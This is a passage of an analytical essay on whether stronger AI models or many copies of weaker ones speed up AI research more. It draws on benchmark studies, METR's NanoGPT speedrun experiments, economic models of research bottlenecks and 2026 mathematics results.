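Variation between problems could also reverse the result on the easier problem above. A weak model might average 3% because it has a 30% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. Ten attempts at each problem would then solve 9.7% of them, and no number of attempts would solve more than 10%. The strong model, which solves 20%, would be better at any budget. A company therefore can't choose between the models using average success rates alone. It also needs to know how much the rates vary between problems, which it can find out only by attempting each problem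 repeatedly.

Weak models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time, since each question had four choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

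Research ideas from AI are also repetitive. Zhong and colleagues' IdeaTaste benchmark compares AI research proposals with the papers people published later. To assess diversity, the researchers measured how much of each proposal also appeared in another proposal from the same group of agents. Human papers on machine learning systems scored 85% for diversity, while agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, told only which field they were working in, scored 17%.

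Assigning topics and letting agents read each other's earlier proposals made the proposals much more varied, but barely more like human research. In the same field, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's diversity rose from 33% to 83%, nearly the human level, but the share of human papers' content that its proposals matched rose only from 0.92% to 0.94%. Human papers matched 13.6% of each other's content. In the field of automated research, the same model with assigned topics covered 192 kinds of task, almost as many as the 200 in human papers, but paired them with different methods than the human papers did.

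Zhong and colleagues also enlarged the groups from 300 proposals to as many as there were human papers, a 3.8- to 17-fold increase depending on the field. The match with human papers rose slowly and leveled off far below the human level. This is decent evidence that more copies of these models would not find what human researchers find, but it is not evidence that a stronger model would. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

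### Teams of agents

Copies can divide a task, check each other's work or report to a coordinator, although coordination uses part of the budget. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of team and gave them all the same tools and token budget. A team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than the single agent.

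Teams also helped less as the single agent got better. Once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents helped little and sometimes hurt performance. When improving an algorithm, agents can search the literature or test unrelated changes in parallel, but they have to wait for one result before using it to design the next experiment. The study didn't test AI research, so it gives little idea of how much of that work is parallel and how much is sequential.

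### Recognizing a success

A weak model's many attempts require more checking. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. On the harder problem above, only about one in 11 of the weak model's accepted answers would be correct, compared with 84% of the strong model's. Somebody would have to examine about 11 accepted answers to find a correct one, and the compute budget for the copies does not include that person's time.

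Experiments with a noisy score have the same problem, because the best of many results is often the luckiest. This happened in a July experiment by METR (2026) on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to cover their own running costs and their experiments, and asked them to beat the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR reran their final training code, neither version was faster than the starting point.

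The newer models did better with the same budget. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, and these gains held up when METR repeated the runs. Spending $10,000 on an older model produced no speedup. This is the closest thing in AI research to a direct test of whether a stronger model is better than more copies, and it clearly favors the stronger models. However, METR reports only one long run for each model, not many separate copies. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained the newer models on this contest, and neither has disclosed whether it does so.

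Human contributors did better still at that budget. METR interviewed two of the most prolific and estimated that they needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human labor would buy about 4%. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two older models. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If each 1% gain takes $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it takes $1,000, the horizon falls to $120.

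### Experiments change the price

The comparison of ten weak attempts with one strong attempt includes only the cost of running the models. In research, each attempt also needs an experiment, which costs the same whichever model designed it. In METR's test, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

Suppose experiments are 80% of the cost of a weak model's attempt. If the strong model itself costs ten times as much to run, its attempt costs 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times as much, so the company gives up only 2.8 weak attempts for each strong one. On the easier problem, 2.8 weak attempts have about an 8% chance of success, so the strong model, at 20%, now does better there too. The more expensive the experiments, the stronger the case for the best available model. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, which made experiments an unusually high share of the cost. But a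 full-scale training run at an AI company costs far more than an 86-second one.

If a company is short of chips rather than money, copies of a model have to share the chips. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model the same chip time. GPT-4o proposed more experiments per run than Opus 5.5 (58 versus 24) but had a much lower compute multiplier (0.06 versus 2.3).

Weaker models also stopped making progress sooner. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's runs. Older models such as o1 often got a first solution working, then spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

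### Thinking longer

A company can also spend more on each attempt by letting one model think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with Opus 5.0, whose compute multiplier was 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They then built a version that had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more in total. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. If it is real, it equals about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely.

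Opus 5.5, a newer model, did about as well without the extra thinking. The long-thinking version of Opus 5.0 cost 42% more than Opus 5.5, which implies that Opus 5.5 cost about 8% more than Opus 5.0 at its ordinary maximum. On this evidence, using a better model is a cheaper way to get research judgment than having an older one think longer, although a company has to develop the better model first.

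Longer thinking could still be worth its cost when experiments are expensive. The 53% is large because TasteVal's experiments cost only about $100 for 40 hours on the chip. If each run's experiments cost $100,000, the extra thinking would add almost nothing to the bill, and even a modest gain in compute efficiency would save many times what the thinking cost.

### Apples out of reach

Each of these comparisons suggests that extra attempts bring large gains at first and then very little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation by comparing the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. In this model, an AI agent is like a short robot that picks quickly but can't reach the upper branches, while people pick slowly at every height. More short robots clear the low branches sooner but still can't reach the high ones.

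In the model, s is the share of improvements within the agents' reach. Spending on people and agents is x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements that nobody has found yet. Then:

share of improvements left = s × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − s) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick. Agents working alone never pick more than s, however large x_A becomes.

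Suppose people find about a tenth of the remaining improvements for each $1 million, while agents can find only 40% of all the improvements but find those five times as fast. After $2 million of spending, agents working alone have found 25% of the improvements and people working alone have found 18%. The two are tied at about $4.4 million, with 36% each. If the budget then doubles, people reach 59% and agents reach 40%. So even if one agent is worth as much as one person, two agents may be worth less than two people.

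The same equation can compare two AI models. Suppose the weak model is the agent above, and a strong model can reach 60% of the improvements but finds them at a fifth of the weak model's rate per dollar.

| Budget | Weak model only | Strong model only | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 37% | 24% | 37% |
| $10 million | 40% | 38% | 46% |
| $20 million | 40% | 52% | 55% |

Here, unlike in the formula for independent attempts, the better choice depends on the size of the budget. Money is better spent on copies of the weak model until they have found most of what they can, and after that on the strong model. With a budget of $10 million or more, the best plan is to spend about $4.2 million on the weak model and the rest on the strong one. Cunningham and Shetty reach the same conclusion about agents and people. They find that a company should use agents first, and switch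 to people when another dollar buys equal progress from either.

This matters for forecasters' growth formulas, which usually give research labor a constant exponent. When Cunningham and Shetty put their apple-picking model into that kind of formula, the exponent on human effort stays constant while the exponent on agents' effort falls as spending rises. A forecast that counts each copy of an AI model as a fixed number of researchers would then overestimate what a very large number of copies can do. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining only if enough undiscovered improvements lie just above the agents' current reach for each generation to extend the reach of the next.

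The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that agents work alone, although people with AI assistants may do better than either people or agents alone. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments and assumes that an agent either can find an improvement or never will. Because it defines easy improvements as those that agents can find, nobody knows in advance which improvements a given agent will be able to find. It also ignores the possibility that human discoveries keep creating new easy improvements for agents.

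### How deep are the ideas that agents find?

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence on whether agents' improvements really are the low apples. An April analysis by METR (2026) sorted its first 77 records, set between May 2024 and March 2026, by how far each idea was from obvious:

- Shallow: using a library, or adjusting a setting
- Moderate: adapting a known method in a way that takes expertise
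- Deep: a new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field
- Breakthrough: new research that others adopt widely

Together the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain. Shallow and moderate changes account for about 21-fold, or nearly nine-tenths of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Easy improvements can add up, so a company that needed only those would do well to buy many cheap copies. But deep ideas appeared throughout the contest, and some mattered far beyond it. The Muon optimizer, a new way of updating a model's internal numbers during training, began there and was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

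Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four used ideas from elsewhere, and METR rated them shallow or moderate. In one, the agent noticed that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR warns that four cases are weak evidence, since recent human records look much the same, and the teams did not disclose how much compute the agents used or how many of their attempts failed. The ratings are also rough because METR classified the records with the help of an AI coding agent.

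In the July experiment, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training code, most of them combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' ideas good enough to accept but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network once it was almost at the target. Without the changes the maintainer would reject, Opus 4.8's gain falls from 1.5% to about 0.9%, and GPT-5.5's from 1% to about 0.5%.

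In a similar case in March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small training program. It tried about 700 changes and kept around 20 (about 3%), which together made training about 11% faster. Automatic testing took few resources, so making many attempts was worthwhile despite the low success rate. But Cunningham and Shetty quote Karpathy as saying that the changes were real improvements and not yet novel research.

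Original ideas also take people a lot of effort. METR estimates that among the human records, an invented change took about eight times as much effort for each 1% gain in speed as one copied from elsewhere. The two contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

If a model's ability limits what its copies can do, a stronger model should solve problems that earlier ones left unsolved. In spring 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said AI had solved about 50 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, with about 600 still open. Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, compared AI tools to jumping machines that had cleared all the low walls they could reach, and he expected them to clear a few more after the next big advance.

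OpenAI announced the next advance on October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which reports a large set of new results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. The papers fully solve about 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. By one AI-generated ranking, the solved problems include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

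Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed problems cost as much as the solved ones, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, so it seems unlikely that many attempts by a much weaker model would have solved them for a similar price.

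Even a very strong model can benefit from a larger budget on a problem at the edge of its ability. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the most striking result, a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the proof needed much more than three hours of computing.

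The release shows what a strong model can do with one attempt, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison with many attempts by a weaker model at the same cost. It also didn't report how often the model would succeed if it retried an unsolved problem. If the model has a similar small chance of solving every problem, consistent with its 9% success rate, ten more attempts at each would solve most of them. If it is nearly certain to solve some problems and has no chance on the others, further attempts would solve almost no more. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them, so outsiders can't tell from the published files which is the case.

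Mathematics would be a good place to run the missing comparison. At release, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so success is easy to recognize even among thousands of attempts. An experimenter could give an older model the same 4,000 problems and as many attempts at each as the same money would buy. AI research has no checker this good, because it takes compute to judge each attempt as well as to make it.

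## Do gains from better researchers continue beyond the best humans?

A stronger model is worth its higher cost only as long as better judgment keeps producing better research. Surveys suggest that it does within the human range, where the best person's experiments are worth about 3.7 times the median person's. But the best models already design small experiments more efficiently than the experts hired to compete with them, so forecasters also need to know what happens above the human range, which surveys of people can't measure. They call the distance between the best human and the best possible researcher "headroom".

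### The case for a lot of headroom

In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Kokotajlo argues that research taste could improve well beyond that of the best humans. Kokotajlo guesses that the very best researchers have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brain size, genes and experience. If such small differences matter so much, slightly different brains could be much better still. In a population trillions of times larger, Kokotajlo expects some people with ordinary-looking brains to have at least ten times the taste of today's best researchers. An AI system can differ from a human brain far more than human brains differ from each other, for example by being a thousand times larger.

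In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times as good as the best humans at choosing experiments. In their survey, a company's best researcher was 3.25 times as good at this as its median researcher, so a 1,000-fold improvement would mean repeating that gain nearly six times. They see no sharp drop in returns at the top of the human range, and no reason to think people are close to the limits of intelligence.

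Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first gains beyond today's geniuses by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something's remaining lifespan is proportional to its age. A pile of leaves that has lasted for days will probably last for days more, and the Great Pyramid, which has lasted for millennia, will probably last for millennia more. Similarly, the best possible human might be as far above today's geniuses as they are above their peers, which would mean about ten times better. They call this "highly speculative", and compare guessing what lies beyond the best possible human to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep the water gets miles from shore.

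The first mind to surpass everyone else may also gain more than its lead over the runner-up suggests, because none of the ideas that only it can reach have been found yet. Suppose ideas are spread evenly by difficulty, and people have found 90 of every 100 within the best human's reach. A mind with 5% more reach can find the remaining ten plus five that were beyond everyone, which is 50% more than the best human can find. AI 2027 goes further and predicts that AI will make discoveries that human civilization never could, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. But the extra five ideas can be found only once, so the advantage lasts only if new ideas extend the mind's reach again.

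### Testing the premises

The tenfold gap that Kokotajlo starts from is larger than the survey evidence supports. The 12 respondents to the AI Futures Project's survey put the best researcher about 2.2 times above the 90th percentile within one company. The gap across the whole field is probably larger, but reputations across a field also depend more on luck.

Large differences in output between human researchers do not imply that much improvement beyond the best humans is possible. In Shockley's eight-step model, modest differences at each step multiply into a 26-fold gap in output, but the success rate at each step cannot exceed 100%. If the best humans succeed at each step 90% of the time, a perfect researcher would be only 2.3 times as productive. Any further gain would have to come from starting more projects or choosing more valuable ones.

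Human taste shows no sign of a limit, but this is also weak evidence, because a limit would be visible only if some people in the sample were near it. How much better the best person in a larger population would be depends on the shape of the distribution. The table assumes that the best researcher alive is one in ten billion.

| Distribution of taste | Best of 1,000 Earths, relative to our best | Best of a million Earths | Best of a trillion Earths |
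|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.42 (survey of 12) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.2 times |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 (journal papers) | 2.7 times | 6.4 times | 29 times |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 32 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

AI 2027 suggests that 1,000 or a million Earths would produce a researcher about ten times better than today's best. Neither lognormal distribution gives a gain that large, and the data on researchers' output mostly show a tail lighter than a power law's. Kokotajlo's claim about a population trillions of times larger holds with the spread found in journal papers but not with the spread found in the survey.

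These calculations do not set a limit for AI, since AI systems are not drawn from the human population. The case for 1,000-fold headroom therefore depends mainly on the argument that possible minds vary far more than human minds do. That argument is reasonable, but it does not show whether the headroom is 1,000-fold or 20-fold.

Kwa doubts, for the same reason, that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. The 50 comes from cubing the 3.7-fold gap. On a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion is that far above the median, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so no survey of humans could confirm or refute the figure.

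### Why some experiments have to be run

Kokotajlo suggests that a researcher with enough taste might need no new experiments, because existing results would be enough to work out the next design. But if those results are consistent with two answers to a question the design depends on, even a perfect reasoner has to run an experiment to find out which is right.

Choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed only up to a point. Suppose that one of about a million equally plausible training recipes is the right one. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the list, so finding the recipe takes about 20 experiments on average even if every one is chosen perfectly. If the best human needs 80, perfect choice would reduce the number of experiments by a factor of four.

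A better researcher can get around this ceiling by designing experiments with more informative results, such as measurements that rule out nine-tenths of the list at once, or by shortening the list before starting. If a careful reading of old results cut the list from a million recipes to 16, four yes-or-no experiments would be enough, a 20-fold improvement on the best human.

A reply to Kokotajlo's post proposes training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than any person could study, so that a company could skip experiments whose results were certain. If AI could predict three-quarters of the results that the best humans now get by experiment, the company would need a quarter as many experiments. A 1,000-fold reduction would mean that 999 of every 1,000 experiments the best humans run are unnecessary, which seems unlikely in a field where experts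 predict results at about chance. The room for improvement beyond the best humans could still be that large if answering some questions people don't now ask would be far more valuable than answering the ones they do.

Taste itself also depends on experiments if, as a critic of the AI Futures Project's model argued, researchers learn it from results and it goes out of date. Suppose each experiment adds e units of taste, a company runs N experiments a year, and a fraction d of its taste becomes obsolete each year. Taste then settles at the level where gains equal losses:

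taste = e × N / d

If AI doubles the pace of progress, d probably doubles too. With no extra compute for experiments, taste would halve unless AI learned twice as much from each experiment.

This is a good reason to doubt that taste can improve quickly without more experiments. It does not show that taste must stop near the human level, because a person sees only a small part of what a company learns. Copies of an AI system could learn from every experiment the company runs and from its old records, though the records would give only a one-time boost because they go out of date too. The copies could also spend much longer thinking about each result.

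### Returns to intelligence in Jones's model

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that people should think about "the marginal returns to intelligence". By this Amodei meant how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and what else holds back progress once intelligence is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones whose growth formula AI forecasters use, turned the question into a model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and makes the pace of progress proportional to an average of the output on all of them:

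pace of progress ∝ (average of output^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ sets how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and enormous output on one task makes up for poor output on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which the slowest tasks dominate. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1, raising one to infinity raises the harmonic mean only to 2.

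Jones then supposes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines in the most productive way. Let s be the share of the budget that goes to machines. If machines become m times as productive at the tasks they already do, and θ is −1, progress speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s × (1 − 1/√m))²

The value of s is about a third in official statistics. A tenfold improvement in the machines then makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and an infinite improvement makes it only 2.25 times as fast, because people still do the other tasks at the old speed. Machines also include microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinitely capable AI speeds up progress by 44%.

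Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to a field where machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the budget.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
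| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

In Jones's model, AI cannot speed up research tenfold, however intelligent it is, until it takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Amodei has described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data center. The model implies that even millions of such geniuses could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human research tasks cannot be done on a computer. The model also gives only the initial speed-up, which shrinks over time if new ideas become harder to find.

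The results depend heavily on θ. In a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones found that θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. They estimated it from differences between the people on a team, so it may not describe machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

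In AI research, the main input that intelligence cannot replace is experiment compute. If a third of research spending goes to staff and the rest to compute, the same formula with θ at −1 implies that infinitely good researchers would speed up progress only 2.25-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this kind of argument in AI 2027. They point out that if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, progress can still more than double, because AI might choose experiments that yield much more progress from the same machine time.

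The disagreement is over whether choosing experiments is one task among many or multiplies the value of all the others. AI 2027 has the better argument. Good judgment makes each hour of compute worth more, so 2.25 is too low to be a ceiling. But the multiplier can't grow forever, because some results can't be predicted without running the experiment.

### Fields where AI has already passed people

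Jones named pure mathematics as a field where superintelligence could multiply progress enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. Results from 2026 support this. On November 20, about six weeks after OpenAI's partial result on the zeros of the zeta function, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The community that maintains the proof checker Lean certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

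The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems resolved recently. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong user djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in 1992–2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The new annual rate is 16 times that record and more than 60 times the old average.

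These results are strong evidence that mathematical ability can go well beyond that of the best humans. Generations of the best mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade, so the AI results don't come mainly from machines searching quickly for counterexamples.

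The burst is also consistent with the idea that the first mind to surpass all others finds a stock of ideas that nobody has used yet. Only 68 problems remain on the list, enough for about another year at the recent pace, and they are probably harder. Mathematicians will pose new ones, but nobody knows how fast AI would solve those. Part of the gain comes from speed and the number of attempts, and djbinder's count cannot separate these from better ideas. People had already picked the problems and agreed on their importance, so the results show that AI can solve hard problems but not that it can choose good ones.

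The case for gains beyond the best humans is strongest in mathematics, which needs few physical experiments. An AI system can try an argument, find the mistake and try again on a computer, and the proof assistant Lean can check the final proof. Chess is similar because a program can simulate play from any position exactly. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, could study for billions of years and never match the best programs.

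Fields that rely on experiments show much smaller gains. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize, but Jones notes that it has not by itself sped up drug design much. A new drug also has to work in cells, animals and finally people. AI research falls somewhere between these cases. Its experiments run entirely on computers and many give a clear score, but they use compute, which is scarce. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

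### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

If better AI researchers were already speeding up AI research, the effect should be visible in the models that companies train. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Companies often express this loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step.

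In a METR post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. At these rates, the nine months after February brought more progress than the previous three years. Progress would normally slow, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

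Several explanations don't involve better researchers. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. In that case, the model OpenAI finished in about March 2026 combined two years of ordinary human research, and the company then used spare compute for a quick series of larger models. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

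The data fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI made most of its progress during that time in the later stages of training. Any recovery after such a long flat stretch looks like a sharp acceleration, so part of the sevenfold figure reflects how slow the earlier period was.

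Better training data could also explain some of the fall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These were small training runs that ended before the acceleration began, and Patel and Han scored the models on fairly easy tests instead of loss. Good data also takes skill to collect and filter, so this explanation doesn't rule out better researchers. But a company can buy data or have its AI systems generate it without anyone's judgment improving.

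OpenAI's method of measuring loss adds further doubt. It uses a fixed set of text from its own code, and the company admits the set is small. A model trained on more code would predict this text better without improving as much at everything else. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. That change came well before 2026, so it could have distorted the earlier slope but not caused the break.

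The cause of faster growth in capability scores is also unclear. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public report that Anthropic's progress is probably already at least twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that AI doing the research is a plausible cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts started in 2024 and still in use, suggests another cause. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same improvement arriving later. In 2024 nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents were not yet good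 enough.

Compute alone does not seem to explain Anthropic's progress. Kaplan, its chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the capability growth in recent years. He also warns that pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company's loss could therefore fall seven times as fast without its overall progress speeding up nearly as much.

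If AI did cause the fall at OpenAI, it could have done so without having better ideas than people. Agents that write code quickly and watch experiments overnight would also speed up progress, as would running more of them. Pachocki expects the big gains from AI-made advances in pretraining to come later, possibly as soon as 2027. If OpenAI published the training compute of the 13 models, readers could separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. To find out whether the methods came from judgment beyond that of its best staff, OpenAI would also have to record who or what proposed each change and which proposals its researchers would have rejected.
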